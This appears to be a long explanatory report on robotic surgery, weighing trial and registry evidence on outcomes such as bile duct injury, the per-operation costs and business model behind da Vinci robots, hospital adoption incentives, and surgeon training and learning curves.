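Surgeons replacing a knee use a different kind of robot. Mako, made by the American company Stryker, is an arm that the surgeon guides by hand while it keeps the cutting tool to a plan based on a CT scan. Without the robot, surgeons use hand tools and make an incision of about the same size, so a trial comparing the two mainly tests the robot's precision.

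RACER-Knee, published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, tested the Mako robot in 339 patients at ten British hospitals. Its main measure was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that patients notice their artificial joint less in daily life. HealthDay's *Robotic Arm-Assisted TKR Offers Similar Outcome to Conventional TKR* (2026) gives average scores after a year of 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. After adjustment, patients treated with ordinary instruments scored 1.5 points higher, with a confidence interval from 7.5 points higher to 4.5 points lower. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 12 points, and the confidence interval excludes one that large. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event.

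The robot helped surgeons follow their plans more closely, as it was designed to do. *RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) reports that the leg's final alignment differed from the surgeon's plan by an average of 2.0 degrees with the robot and 2.8 degrees without it. The operation took 10.5 minutes longer with the robot. The 0.8-degree improvement may be too small for a patient to feel, or surgeons may not yet know the best alignment for each knee, in which case following the plan more closely brings little benefit.

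Earlier studies of knee robots had been more encouraging. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* pooled six studies with 542 patients and found that those who had robotic surgery scored 5.6 points higher on the same scale after a year. RACER-Knee's confidence interval excludes a benefit of that size. *Forgotten joint score one year after robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty* (Guerreiro, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) compared 181 patients in Brazil and found scores of 72.5 with a robot and 61.8 without one, but the study was retrospective and not randomised.

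Expectation may explain part of the contrast, because people who know that a robot helped with their knee surgery may expect a better result and report one. Patients in RACER-Knee could not tell which operation they had had, because surgeons made small sham cuts on those who had ordinary surgery to match the marks left by the robot's tracking pins. Patients who choose a robot, or can afford one, may also differ in other ways that affect recovery.

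An Australian trial of 303 patients, RASKAL, compared the Mako robot with computer navigation, an older technology that shows surgeons where to cut but leaves them to cut by hand. Meneghini (2026), an American knee surgeon, reports in the editorial *The Robot in the Room* that the groups' pain and function scores differed by 2.8 points after two years, a difference that could be due to chance. The robotic operations were 11.5 minutes shorter, and surgeons preferred the robot in 82% of cases.

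More exact placement might eventually make the artificial joints last longer, but neither trial has run long enough to show whether it does. According to the University of Warwick's *RACER-KNEE Trial Results*, the researchers will follow their patients for ten years. ISRCTN's *Comparing the clinical and cost-effectiveness of robotic assisted total hip replacement* (2021), the public registration of a sister trial called RACER-Hip, lists a target of 378 patients, a recruitment end date of September 2023 and no results.

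Robotic repair of groin hernias has spread quickly despite limited trial evidence. RIVAL, the trial that *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* singles out for long-term results, had 102 patients. Robotic and laparoscopic patients did not differ in pain, quality of life or wound problems. Within two years, one hernia had come back in each group, and a quarter of the patients had dropped out of follow-up. A trial that small could miss a large difference in how often hernias return.

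In a trial of 124 patients with hernias in the front of the abdomen, none of the robotic patients and 11% of the laparoscopic patients needed another operation within two years. The trial was not designed to measure repeat operations, and the two groups reported similar pain and satisfaction.

### Gallbladder removal

Gallbladder removal is a hard test for the robot because laparoscopy already gives patients small cuts and quick recovery. The robot can only add a little comfort or change the rate of bile duct injury, the complication surgeons fear most. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the short tube that connects it to the bile duct. If inflammation or scarring hides the anatomy, the surgeon may cut or clip the bile duct by mistake. The patient then often needs a major operation to connect the liver's ducts directly to the bowel.

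Such injuries are so rare that a randomised trial would need a very large number of patients to compare their rates, so the evidence comes from hospital records and insurance claims. The four main studies reached opposite conclusions.

| Study | Robotic operations | Injury rate, robotic | Injury rate, laparoscopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, 2010–2019 (Kalata and colleagues) | 25,084 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
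| Medicare, 2010–2021 (Mullens and colleagues) | 10,980 | 0.72% | 0.23% |
| Commercial insurance, acute cases, 2016–2021 (OR Manager) | 35,037 | about 0.38% | about 0.38% |
| Mayo Clinic, 2014–2025 (American College of Surgeons) | 3,515 | 0.65% | 1.02% |

Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, used records from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, to compare 25,084 robotic operations with about a million laparoscopic ones. They counted a bile duct injury only if the patient needed surgery to repair it within a year. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, diagnosis and year, the risk was 3.16 times as high with the robot, or about one extra serious injury in every 200 operations. Overall complication rates were almost the same, at 20.5% and 20.6%.

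Surgeons may have chosen the robot for the hardest cases, and records of this kind do not show how inflamed the gallbladder was. Kalata and colleagues tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, something that affects which treatment patients get but has no other effect on how they fare. They used the share of gallbladder removals done robotically in the patient's region during the year before surgery. Patients are more likely to get robotic surgery where surgeons use robots often, but living there does not make the gallbladder any worse. Comparing patients by their region's robot use is therefore closer to a randomized comparison.

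With this method the injury rates were 0.4% and 0.2%, and the relative risk fell from 3.16 to 1.88 (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.63). Differences between patients therefore probably explain much of the original gap, but a smaller gap remained. However, regions with many robots may also have many surgeons who are just learning to use them, and the analysis cannot separate the effect of the robot from the effect of inexperience.

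The study's breakdown of planned and urgent operations also suggests this. Surgeons injured the duct more often in planned operations (1.3% robotic, 0.5% laparoscopic) than in urgent ones (0.3% and 0.2%), even though urgent patients usually have more inflamed tissue. This is probably because the data covered only people who stayed in hospital, at least for observation. Many patients go home soon after a planned gallbladder removal, and something has gone wrong for a large share of those who stay.

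A third of the robotic patients had planned operations, compared with 15% of the laparoscopic patients, and the main analysis did not adjust for this. The relative risk was 2.64 for planned operations and 1.87 for urgent ones. Both are lower than the overall figure of 3.16, so the mix of patients inflated that figure. The data fit a doubling of risk, or somewhat more, better than a tripling.

Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, addressed the objection about difficult cases. They sorted Medicare patients into three equal groups by predicted risk of complications and compared the two methods within each group. Among low-risk patients, the rate of bile duct injury was 0.47% with robotic surgery and 0.15% with laparoscopic surgery. Among high-risk patients, it was 1.03% with robotic surgery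 and 0.33% with laparoscopic surgery. Low-risk patients who had robotic surgery were therefore injured more often than high-risk patients who had laparoscopic surgery.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The relative risks in the three groups were 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11, with almost identical confidence intervals, and real data rarely match so closely. The most likely explanation is that the rates come from a statistical model with a single robot effect for everyone, which would produce nearly the same ratio in every group even if the true ratios differed. The risk score also predicted general complications, such as readmission, so it may not reflect how hard the operation is. An old patient with heart failure can have an easy gallbladder operation. The two Medicare studies share several researchers at the University of Michigan and most of their years of data, so the newer one is not an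 independent confirmation.

*Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care despite similar injury rates* (2025), an article in the trade magazine *OR Manager*, describes a *JAMA Surgery* study with a different result. The study covered patients with commercial insurance who had surgery for acute gallbladder disease, and it matched each of 35,037 robotic patients with a laparoscopic patient of similar age, weight and health. Both groups had a bile duct injury rate of about 0.38%, or roughly 130 injuries each, which is enough that a doubling or tripling of the risk would have been obvious.

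But major complications were more common with the robot, at 8.37% against 5.50%. The Medicare pattern was the reverse, with equal overall complication rates but different rates of bile duct injury. The researchers suggested that surgeons may have chosen the robot for harder cases. If so, equal injury rates would be slight evidence in the robot's favour.

The Mayo Clinic study, summarised in the American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026), is the only one of the four with direct information about the state of the gallbladder. The researchers studied 23,513 operations and graded the disease in acute cases on two standard scales, one of which records what the surgeon saw during the operation. They also adjusted for how many operations each surgeon had done. Surgeons used the robot more often for badly inflamed gallbladders, as its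 defenders had said. Even so, the raw rate of bile duct injury was lower with the robot, and among patients with acute inflammation the adjusted odds of injury were 71% lower.

That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.07 to 0.78, because the robotic group had only 23 injuries in total. It also comes from a single organisation with well-trained surgeons and plenty of patients.

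The studies also counted different injuries. The laparoscopic injury rate was 0.2% in Medicare and 1.02% at the Mayo Clinic, a gap that surgeons' skill is unlikely to explain. The Medicare studies counted only injuries that needed major repair, while the Mayo researchers used the Strasberg scale, which also includes small leaks that often heal after a minor procedure. The robot could therefore reduce small leaks and still lead to more severed ducts when the surgeon is inexperienced.

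Insurance codes may have favoured laparoscopy in another way. When an operation goes badly, a laparoscopic surgeon is more likely than a robotic one to convert to open surgery. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review by Mukadam, Dang and colleagues (2026), reports that in large national databases the odds of conversion are about half as high with a robot. If a hospital records the converted operation as open, any injury is counted under open surgery instead of laparoscopy. In the Medicare data, the injury rate for open surgery was 2.9%.

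Experience may explain more of the disagreement than anything else. In Kalata and colleagues' data, the robotic injury rate was 1.1% in the hospitals that did the fewest robotic gallbladder removals and 0.6% in those that did the most. It also fell from 0.9% before October 2015 to 0.5% afterwards, though part of the fall may come from the new coding system Medicare adopted that month. Mullens and colleagues suspect that surgeons learning the robot use gallbladder removals as practice cases, and these surgeons may need many operations to match their laparoscopic results.

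Mukadam and colleagues cite groups of 4,000 to 5,000 robotic operations by experienced surgeons in which the rate of major injury was between zero and 0.1%. Hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them, but the figures show what experienced surgeons can achieve.

On this evidence, the spread of the robot in the 2010s probably caused some extra serious injuries among older Americans, mostly while surgeons were learning to use it. There is no good evidence that robotic surgery is more dangerous than laparoscopy when surgeons are practised in the method they use, and there is some evidence that it helps when the gallbladder is badly inflamed. Patients gain little from the robot in routine gallbladder removals, and Mukadam and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support replacing laparoscopy in uncomplicated cases.

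### Pooling fourteen million operations

In September 2026 Intuitive announced the largest comparison so far, a pooled analysis of more than 14 million operations for 13 non-cancerous conditions (Intuitive, *New meta-analysis shows statistically significant improvements in patient outcomes*, 2026). A surgeon at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, led the work, and Intuitive's own researchers took part.

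Compared with laparoscopic surgery, robotic surgery had 54% lower odds of conversion to open surgery. Patients went home about four hours earlier and back to work about two days sooner. Complications, infections, readmissions and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. Robotic operations took 24 minutes longer.

The patients who had robotic surgery had 46% lower odds of complications and 60% lower odds of a wound infection than those who had open surgery, and they returned to work about five days sooner. These larger differences are of little use to a hospital that already offers laparoscopy.

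The company's involvement is a reason to read the choice of outcomes with care, although the comparisons with laparoscopy show modest results, including several findings of no difference. A bigger problem is that only 13 of the 366 pooled studies were randomised trials. Another 231 looked back at patients already treated, and 101 drew on large databases.

Adding patients reduces random error but not bias. If surgeons tend to use the robot on patients who are likely to recover well, or if hospitals that own robots also discharge patients earlier, many studies will share the same bias, and pooling fourteen million operations will only make the biased estimate more precise. The knee studies are a smaller example, since their pooled estimate showed a benefit that a later masked trial did not find. Many of the database studies may also have counted some of the same patients.

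Pooling studies also cannot show how a surgeon's experience affects the result unless the original studies recorded that experience, and insurance databases generally do not. Results for benign conditions do not carry over to cancer, for which keyhole surgery is not always safe. Kalata and colleagues note that the FDA issued a safety warning after studies suggested worse cancer outcomes from robotic surgery for breast and cervical cancer.

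## What does a robotic operation cost, and why do hospitals buy the robots?

American hospitals paid Intuitive about $3,300 for each da Vinci operation in 2024, counting robots, repairs and instruments but not the hospitals' own staff. Christopher Childers, a surgeon at the University of Washington, calculated this by dividing the company's revenue of $5.6 billion by 1.7 million operations (Fox, 2026, *Cost of Robotic Surgery Remains Complex Equation*).

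*Estimation of the Acquisition and Operating Costs for Robotic Surgery* (Childers and Maggard-Gibbons, 2018) had already used the same method, drawing on Intuitive's financial statements because nobody had published a benchmark and earlier comparisons had left out key expenses. Its estimate for 2017 was nearly $3,600 per operation. At that time, the disposable supplies for a laparoscopic gallbladder removal cost less than $1,000.

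The cost in dollars has changed little since. In the third quarter of 2026, Intuitive's revenue was $3.05 billion and surgeons did more than 10,000 da Vinci operations a day, so its revenue per operation worldwide was at most about $3,300. American consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between 2017 and 2024, so the real cost fell, but Childers warns that part of the fall may reflect a shift towards simpler operations.

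*Just What Is the Cost of Robotic Surgery* calls the 2018 estimate a lower bound because it leaves out the costs of longer operations, staff training and changes to the building. But the estimate may be too high in one respect, because when the number of robots is growing, hospitals' spending in any year includes machines that they will use for years.

### The parts of the bill

A da Vinci 5, the newest model, costs $1.8 million to $2.5 million, according to Fox, and older models cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $1 million. Hospitals also pay for a service contract. Intuitive earned $472.4 million from services in the second quarter of 2026 and had about 12,800 robots in place, including Ion. At that rate, it earns roughly $148,000 a year in service revenue per robot.

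A hospital can use a da Vinci instrument about 10 times, or sometimes 18, before it has to buy another. Intuitive's revenue from da Vinci instruments and accessories is about $1,860 per operation, up from $1,800 a year earlier, according to *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Bannon, 2026).

*Cost of ownership assessment for a da Vinci robot* estimates fixed and variable costs using about 6,000 operations at 14 American hospitals. At a hospital that did 424 robotic operations a year, the fixed cost was $984 per operation. Supplies and staff added $8,025 on average, ranging from $3,325 for a gallbladder removal to $16,986 for a rectal resection. Da Vinci supplies made up 21.9% of that variable cost, or about $1,760. Staff made up 28.6%, and other supplies, many of which a laparoscopic operation would probably need too, made up 49.5%.

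At a busy hospital, then, the robot accounts for only about a ninth of the total cost. Instruments contribute more to the cost difference between robotic and laparoscopic surgery. Mukadam and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 gallbladder removals, in which disposable instruments cost a median of $1,309 with the robot and $534 without it. After adjustment for patient and surgeon, robotic supplies cost about $800 more. *Robotic surgery in gastrointestinal cancers* attributes 70% to 85% of the extra variable cost at a Brazilian cancer centre to materials, mostly robotic disposables.

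Published cost comparisons often leave out the price of the robot. *Economic impact of robotic liver resection* found that only 8 of 32 studies counted indirect costs such as buying and maintaining the robot. In one study of 29 patients, operating-room supplies cost $7,600 with the robot and $6,540 with laparoscopy, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers added the robot's purchase and maintenance, the cost with the robot rose to $9,720 and the difference became significant.

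### A worked example

The extra cost of a robotic operation over a laparoscopic one can be written as:

extra cost = (P / L + S) / n + I + m × t

P is the price of the robot, L its life in years, S the yearly service contract and n the number of operations a year. I is the extra cost of instruments, m the extra minutes in the operating room and t the cost of each of those minutes.

A hospital that buys a robot for $2.1 million, keeps it for seven years and pays $150,000 a year for service would have a fixed cost of $450,000 a year, close to the $417,000 implied by the 14-hospital study. In this example, the instrument cost is the $800 from gallbladder removal, and the extra time is the 24 minutes from Intuitive's pooled analysis of 14 million operations.

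The cost of a minute of operating time is harder to estimate. *The Surgical Renaissance*, a review of lung surgery, describes a comparison in which robotic operations cost $3,182 more than keyhole operations without a robot. The difference would no longer have been statistically significant if the robotic operations had been 68 minutes shorter, or the hospital stays 1.86 days shorter. That implies a cost of at most about $47 a minute and $1,700 a day at the prices of the time, so 24 minutes would cost at most about $1,100.

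| Operations a year | Robot and service, per operation | Extra instruments | Extra time | Total extra cost | Hospital days the robot would have to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,500 | $800 | $1,100 | $6,400 | 3.8 |
| 250 | $1,800 | $800 | $1,100 | $3,700 | 2.2 |
| 500 | $900 | $800 | $1,100 | $2,800 | 1.6 |

Going from 100 to 250 operations a year cuts the extra cost per operation by $2,700, while going from 250 to 500 cuts it by only $900. The extra cost never falls below $1,900, however busy the robot is, because every operation uses instruments and time. A hospital with spare operating-room time might reasonably leave out the $1,100 for time, but the $800 for instruments would remain.

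Shorter stays can't cover the robot's extra cost when the alternative is laparoscopy. Patients in the pooled analysis went home about four hours earlier with the robot. At $1,700 a day, that saves less than $300. Most people who have a laparoscopic gallbladder removal go home the same day.

A robot can pay for itself if it replaces open surgery and shortens hospital stays. If the extra costs were the same, a robot that shortened each stay by three days would break even at about 140 operations a year, and one that shortened it by two days would need 300, about the average for a da Vinci. Both figures are optimistic, because large operations use more instruments and an empty bed saves the full $1,700 only if the hospital fills it or cuts staff. In PORTAL, the pancreatic surgery trial, three fewer days in hospital did not offset the robot's extra cost.

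Conversions to open surgery are expensive but uncommon. If surgeons convert 4% of laparoscopic operations and the robot halves that rate, a hospital doing 250 robotic operations a year would spend an extra $3,700 on each of 50 patients to prevent one conversion. Each prevented conversion would have to save $185,000 for the robot to break even. Preventing conversions is a good reason to use the robot for difficult operations, where conversions are more common, but a poor financial reason to use it for everyone.

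Published estimates of how many operations a hospital must do to justify a robot vary widely. *Minimum caseload for cost-effective robotic-assisted surgery* reviewed ten economic studies, with thresholds that included 49 operations a year in one, more than 200 in a study of rectal cancer and 300 in one of partial knee replacement. Some of the spread comes from the studies' different standards. A robot is cost-effective if the health it adds is worth the extra money, and cost-neutral if it adds no cost. In the partial knee study, a robot needed more than 900 operations a year to be cost-neutral, compared with 300 to be cost-effective.

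Cost-effectiveness also depends on how much patients benefit. If a trial such as RACER-Knee shows no improvement in how patients feel, the threshold from any model that assumed an improvement will be too low.

### How Intuitive earns its money

Intuitive's revenue was $2,892.3 million in the second quarter of 2026. Instruments and accessories brought in $1,734.9 million and services $472.4 million, together 76% of the total. The other 24% came from selling and leasing robots. Of the 468 da Vinci robots the company placed that quarter, 254 were on operating leases, and for 131 of those the hospital's payments depended on how much it used the robot.

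Brian Mitzman directs robotic surgery at the University of Utah's hospitals, and Intuitive pays him to supervise other surgeons' training. He told Fox that in these deals the manufacturer spreads the robot's price over seven years and the number of operations it expects, then charges a fee for each operation, so the hospital needs little money up front.

In the worked example, a fee per operation means that the hospital doing 100 operations a year no longer has to spread $450,000 over them, and Intuitive takes on part of the risk that the robot stands idle. Mitzman expects this to help small and rural hospitals. But Intuitive still has to recover the cost of the machine, so it has a reason to prefer hospitals that will use the robot often.

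The need for physical hardware seems to explain only part of why robotic surgery is expensive. Unlike software, robotic surgery uses up physical parts in every operation, but hospitals pay much more for those parts than they cost to make. Intuitive spent $777 million making the products that it sold or leased for $2,420 million that quarter, about a third of the revenue. The rest paid for research, sales staff, other overheads and profit.

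Bannon reports that Intuitive plans to lower hospitals' costs from the first half of 2027 by letting them use some instruments more times and offering volume discounts. The additional uses still need 510(k) clearance, the FDA's route for devices similar to ones already on sale. The company is targeting common operations for non-cancerous conditions, where it says cost can limit the use of robots. It expects these changes, together with price cuts after a policy change in China, to reduce instrument revenue per operation by 3% to 5%, or roughly $55 to $95. Even if all the savings went to half of operations, they would cover less than a quarter of the $800 gap in gallbladder removal.

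### Repair lawsuits and new rivals

In October 2026 Intuitive agreed to pay $450 million to settle a class action by hospitals, which accused it of monopolising the market for servicing da Vinci robots. Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit* reports that a federal judge in California still has to approve the deal. The amount is slightly less than Intuitive earned from services in one quarter. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the charge reduced the company's earnings to $1.49 a share, compared with $3.00 when the charge and other adjustments are excluded. The settlement does not establish that Intuitive broke the law.

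In a second case, Surgical Instrument Service, a repair company, accuses Intuitive of blocking other firms from refurbishing da Vinci instruments. A lower court had ruled against the repair company, partly because of the "Kodak factors", a test from a Supreme Court case about photocopier repairs. Under that test, a company that faces competition when it sells a machine can still have a monopoly over repairs, for example if customers can't easily foresee repair costs or switch to another machine.

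In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, joined the repair company in arguing that the court was wrong to require proof of those factors (Law360 covered the hearing in *Robo-Surgery Co., FTC Urge 9th Circ. To Revive Antitrust Case*). The appeals court agreed in August and revived the suit (Law360, *9th Circ. Revives $140M Robo-Surgery Antitrust Case*).

The case matters for the cost of an operation because an instrument's price per use depends on how many times a hospital may use it. If an instrument lasted 18 operations instead of 10, each use would cost 44% less. Independent repairers could lower the price in the same way if the refurbished instruments were safe.

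Competition from other robots is newer in the United States. The FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo in December 2025, and surgeons did the first commercial operations with it at the start of 2026. MedTech Dive describes the new entrants as the first serious challenge to the da Vinci in the United States in over two decades. CMR Surgical, which makes the Versius robot, and Distalmotion are aiming at outpatient surgery centres, which Intuitive says handle just under 10% of American soft-tissue operations. Intuitive put 18 robots into such centres in the third quarter of 2026, 15 of them the XiR, a refurbished version of its previous model.

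Rivals to the da Vinci do not necessarily make robotic surgery much cheaper. *Exploratory activity-based direct cost analysis of robotic platforms in urologic surgery* compared three robots at one institution. At 250 operations a year, a prostate removal cost about €8,080 with the da Vinci, €7,860 with Hugo and €8,430 with Versius. The yearly equipment cost was between €420,000 and €436,000 for all three. Increasing the da Vinci's use from 150 to 400 operations a year cut the cost per operation by about €1,750, several times the saving from choosing the cheapest robot.

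### Why hospitals buy without a clear saving

American insurers do not pay more for a robotic operation than for a laparoscopic one, Childers told Fox. Medicare and most other payers give the hospital a fixed sum for each kind of stay or procedure, so the hospital keeps what it saves by discharging patients sooner but must also pay for the robot. In a study of American cancer patients' own costs, summarised in CancerNetwork's *Perioperative Costs Vary Significantly According to Surgical Technique*, researchers concluded that hospitals seem to absorb the cost of buying and maintaining the robots. They suggested that robotic surgery may still be profitable overall, or that hospitals may be responding to patients' demand.

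Some benefits do not improve the hospital's finances. Patients in the pooled analysis returned to work two days sooner, which is valuable to them and their employers, but a hospital that receives a fixed payment earns nothing from this.

Hospitals also buy robots to recruit surgeons. Most American general surgeons now learn to use the robot during their training, and Mitzman says a hospital without one will have far fewer applicants. A vacant post can cost a hospital more in lost operations than the robot costs. In the worked example, the robot costs $450,000 a year, so a surgeon whose work brought in that much above its other costs would justify the robot even if no patient went home earlier. As more surgeons train on robots, recruitment becomes a stronger reason to buy one, and the purchase becomes harder to reverse.

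Surgeons' comfort matters too. Laparoscopy requires awkward positions that often cause neck, back and joint injuries, while a surgeon at a console can sit down. Childers suggests that surgeons ask whether the robot would make them less likely to stop work because of pain. If it did, hospitals would lose fewer operations to sick leave, but the worked example, like most comparisons of cost per operation, doesn't count that benefit.

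Finally, patients ask for the robot. Mitzman attributes this demand to the companies' marketing and says some patients will accept only a robotic operation. Each hospital then has a reason to buy a robot to keep its patients, even if the robots only move patients between hospitals, with no gain for the region as a whole.

### Do robots bring in patients?

Japan offers a good test because its national insurance covers robotic prostate removal. Funada, Kamei and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan*, followed 288 hospitals from 2016 to 2023. Of these, 189 had a robot at the start, 77 acquired one during the study and 22 never did.

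The hospitals that bought a robot went from an average of 33.9 prostate removals a year to 56.8, while those that never bought one went from 34.4 to 39.3. Subtracting the second increase (4.9) from the first (22.9) gives 18 extra operations a year for each hospital that bought a robot. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all the hospitals alike, such as a rise in cancer diagnoses, and of any fixed difference between them.

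Funada and colleagues used a refined version that allows for hospitals buying in different years, and compared each buyer with hospitals that had not yet bought. They estimated 17.4 extra prostate removals a year (confidence interval 10.7 to 24.1), or 12.0 when they included hospitals with incomplete records. A third method gave between 3.7 and 10.7, depending on the year since purchase. All three estimates point to an increase, but its size is uncertain.

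The design relies on the buyers and the other hospitals following the same trend if nobody had bought a robot. The two groups moved roughly in parallel before the purchases, which supports that assumption. But the parallel trends can't rule out that a hospital bought a robot in the same year that it hired a well-known surgeon, who would have attracted patients anyway. Also, only 22 hospitals never bought a robot, and they were smaller and more often outside the most populous prefectures.

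The extra patients would pay for only part of the robot. At the American figure of $450,000 a year, 17 extra operations would each have to earn about $26,000 above their own costs to cover the expense. A hospital therefore also needs to use the robot for its existing patients and for other kinds of operation.

A comparison of hospitals can't show whether the extra patients would otherwise have had surgery elsewhere. Economists call it business stealing when a hospital that has just bought a robot draws patients from a hospital without one. Each patient who moves adds one operation at the hospital with the robot and removes one at the other, so the difference between them grows by two although the total number of operations has not changed.

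Horn, Sacarny and Zhou addressed that problem in a 2022 study of American prostate surgery, which Funada and colleagues describe. They first compared hospitals and found that buying a robot raised the number of prostate removals. They then compared whole local markets, where patients switching hospitals do not change the total. Part of the increase came from patients moving between hospitals, and the rest was growth in the market as a whole.

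Earlier Japanese research also points to business stealing. When a hospital with a robot appeared nearby, hospitals without one went longer between prostate removals.

Neither design shows whether the additional operations benefited the patients. Some men may previously have been too difficult to operate on. Others may have had slow-growing cancers that needed no surgery, and prostate removal can leave a man incontinent or impotent. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need each patient's age, cancer stage and later health, which Funada and colleagues' hospital totals do not include. Japan has strengthened the incentive to operate with robots. Webull's *Intuitive Surgical Stock Sinks to 52-Week Low* reports that payment rules in force since June 2026 cover more robotic procedures and reward hospitals for higher use.

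## How long does it take to train a surgeon on a robot?

The Royal College of Surgeons of England (RCS England) recommends in *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025) that an experienced surgeon in England who is new to robots spend about 30 hours on a simulator and do ten supervised operations before operating alone. A busy surgeon could do this within a few months. Becoming as safe with the robot as with laparoscopy can take far longer. For gallbladder removal, American researchers estimated that it takes 300 to 450 operations, and most of the surgeons in their data had done fewer than ten.

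### From the simulator to operating alone

Training starts with an online course. The robot's maker then teaches surgeons how to use its machine, including how to attach the arms and what to do when something fails. Next, surgeons practise on a simulator, using the real console to move virtual instruments, until every score for dexterity and accuracy is above 90%. They then do exercises on models, animal tissue or human cadavers.

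Next, the surgeon watches an experienced robotic surgeon do at least two operations. RCS England recommends that the nurses, anaesthetist and assistant join the surgeon for at least one day of operations. Surgeons on a robotic fellowship (6 to 12 months of specialist training at a busy hospital) also assist at the bedside in 10 to 15 operations.

The surgeon then operates on patients while a proctor supervises and can take over at any point. A proctor brought in from outside should have done more than 100 operations on the same make of robot. RCS England recommends ten proctored operations, or five after a fellowship. It also advises learners to avoid operating on patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, because internal fat hides the anatomy.

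A hospital committee reviews the proctor's reports and decides whether the surgeon may operate alone. Permission may cover only one make of robot and certain operations. The committee should also check the surgeon's results over the first 20 or so cases, which RCS England calls the early learning curve. A surgeon who does no robotic surgery for more than 60 days should pass the simulator exercises again or operate under observation.

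### Who sets the rules

Hospitals can ignore these recommendations. RCS England says that the NHS has no national protocol or minimum requirement for robotic training, and it calls its numbers indicative because long-term evidence is sparse. The Australasian college, RACS, similarly noted in its *Robot Assisted Surgery Working Party Final Report and Recommendations* (2023) that robots had entered practice there with no standardised training.

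In the United States each hospital decides which surgeons may do which operations, a process called credentialing. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, identifies the lack of a universal standard as the largest contributor to hospitals' legal risk from robotic surgery. According to the review, Intuitive has trained surgeons but has had no legal power to require certification. The American Board of Surgery, which certifies American surgeons, regards the robot as an enabling technology rather than a separate discipline, so it has had little reason to examine surgeons on it separately.

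*What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* collects typical hospital criteria from several professional bodies. These criteria emphasize skill in conventional surgery more than skill with the robot. An applicant must already have permission to do the operation without a robot, and must have done at least 20 open or laparoscopic operations in the past year with acceptable results. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends only three to five proctored robotic cases before a surgeon works alone, and 20 to 24 cases a year afterwards.

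Nobody knows how well such thresholds protect patients. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) notes that many hospitals use the number of proctored cases as a stand-in for proficiency, and that no data connect credentialing to a surgeon's results.

Companies fill much of the gap. *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery*, another 2026 review, describes the training of general surgeons as highly variable, inconsistently regulated and driven by industry. Makers have the machines, the simulators and lists of willing proctors, but they earn money from every operation, so they benefit when surgeons start early. RCS England tries to limit this conflict of interest by having companies teach the device and surgeons teach the operation. It still expects companies to pay for the initial training and keep the register of proctors.

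### The estimate of 300 to 450 operations

In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) used Medicare claims from 2010 to 2019 to follow 4,443 surgeons through 15,145 robotic gallbladder removals. They estimated that a surgeon's rate of bile duct injury fell to the national average for laparoscopy after 300 to 450 robotic operations. Of the surgeons, 3,867 (87%) had done fewer than 10.

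| Robotic gallbladder removals a year | Years to reach 300 | Years to reach 450 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 6 | 9 |
| 100 | 3 | 4.5 |

A surgeon who does 20 a year, about the number the urologists' society recommends for keeping permission, could retire before matching laparoscopy.

The estimate has several weaknesses, and they do not all bias it in the same direction. Medicare covers only some of a surgeon's patients, so Sheetz and colleagues divided each surgeon's count of Medicare operations by the share of the hospital's admissions that Medicare paid for. If that share was 40%, they counted 4 Medicare operations as 10. But people who need their gallbladder out are younger than hospital patients in general, and the records probably miss those who went home the same day. Surgeons had therefore probably done more robotic operations than this method counted.

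That undercount makes the 87% figure too high and the estimate of 300 to 450 operations too low. If surgeons did twice as many operations as the formula suggests, they reached the laparoscopic injury rate after 600 to 900 operations. Sheetz and colleagues point to another error in the same direction. A surgeon's first robotic case in Medicare may not have been their first ever, so some apparent beginners already had practice.

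The bigger problem is that few surgeons can have reached 300 operations, since 87% never reached ten. At the 0.7% injury rate that Kalata and colleagues found in Medicare records for the same years, the 15,145 operations in the data would produce about 106 injuries, nearly all of them early in surgeons' experience. Researchers need about 5,000 operations to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from a benchmark of 0.2% with the usual statistical power. That is a third of all the operations in the data, and it is almost impossible that so many came from surgeons past their 300th case. The far end of the curve must therefore depend heavily on the shape of the statistical model.

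The surgeons who continued may also have been better from the start or worked in better hospitals, in which case the falling injury rate partly reflects who stayed. To check for this, Sheetz and colleagues analyzed high-volume surgeons separately. Their data also don't include surgeons' other robotic operations, so someone who had done 200 robotic hernia repairs would have counted as a novice at their first robotic gallbladder removal.

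The data support the claims that injuries became rarer with practice and that most surgeons who tried the operation in the 2010s got little practice. The figure of 300 to 450 is much less certain and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Why other learning curves look shorter

Published learning curves for most other operations are far shorter. *Safe Implementation of Robotic Colorectal Surgery* gives ranges for bowel surgery, and *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* gives figures for laparoscopic rectal surgery. The liver figure comes from *Learning curve analysis of 100 consecutive robotic liver resections*, which follows one surgeon who already had open and laparoscopic experience.

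| Operation | Operations needed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic gallbladder removal | 300–450 | Bile duct injuries compared with laparoscopy |
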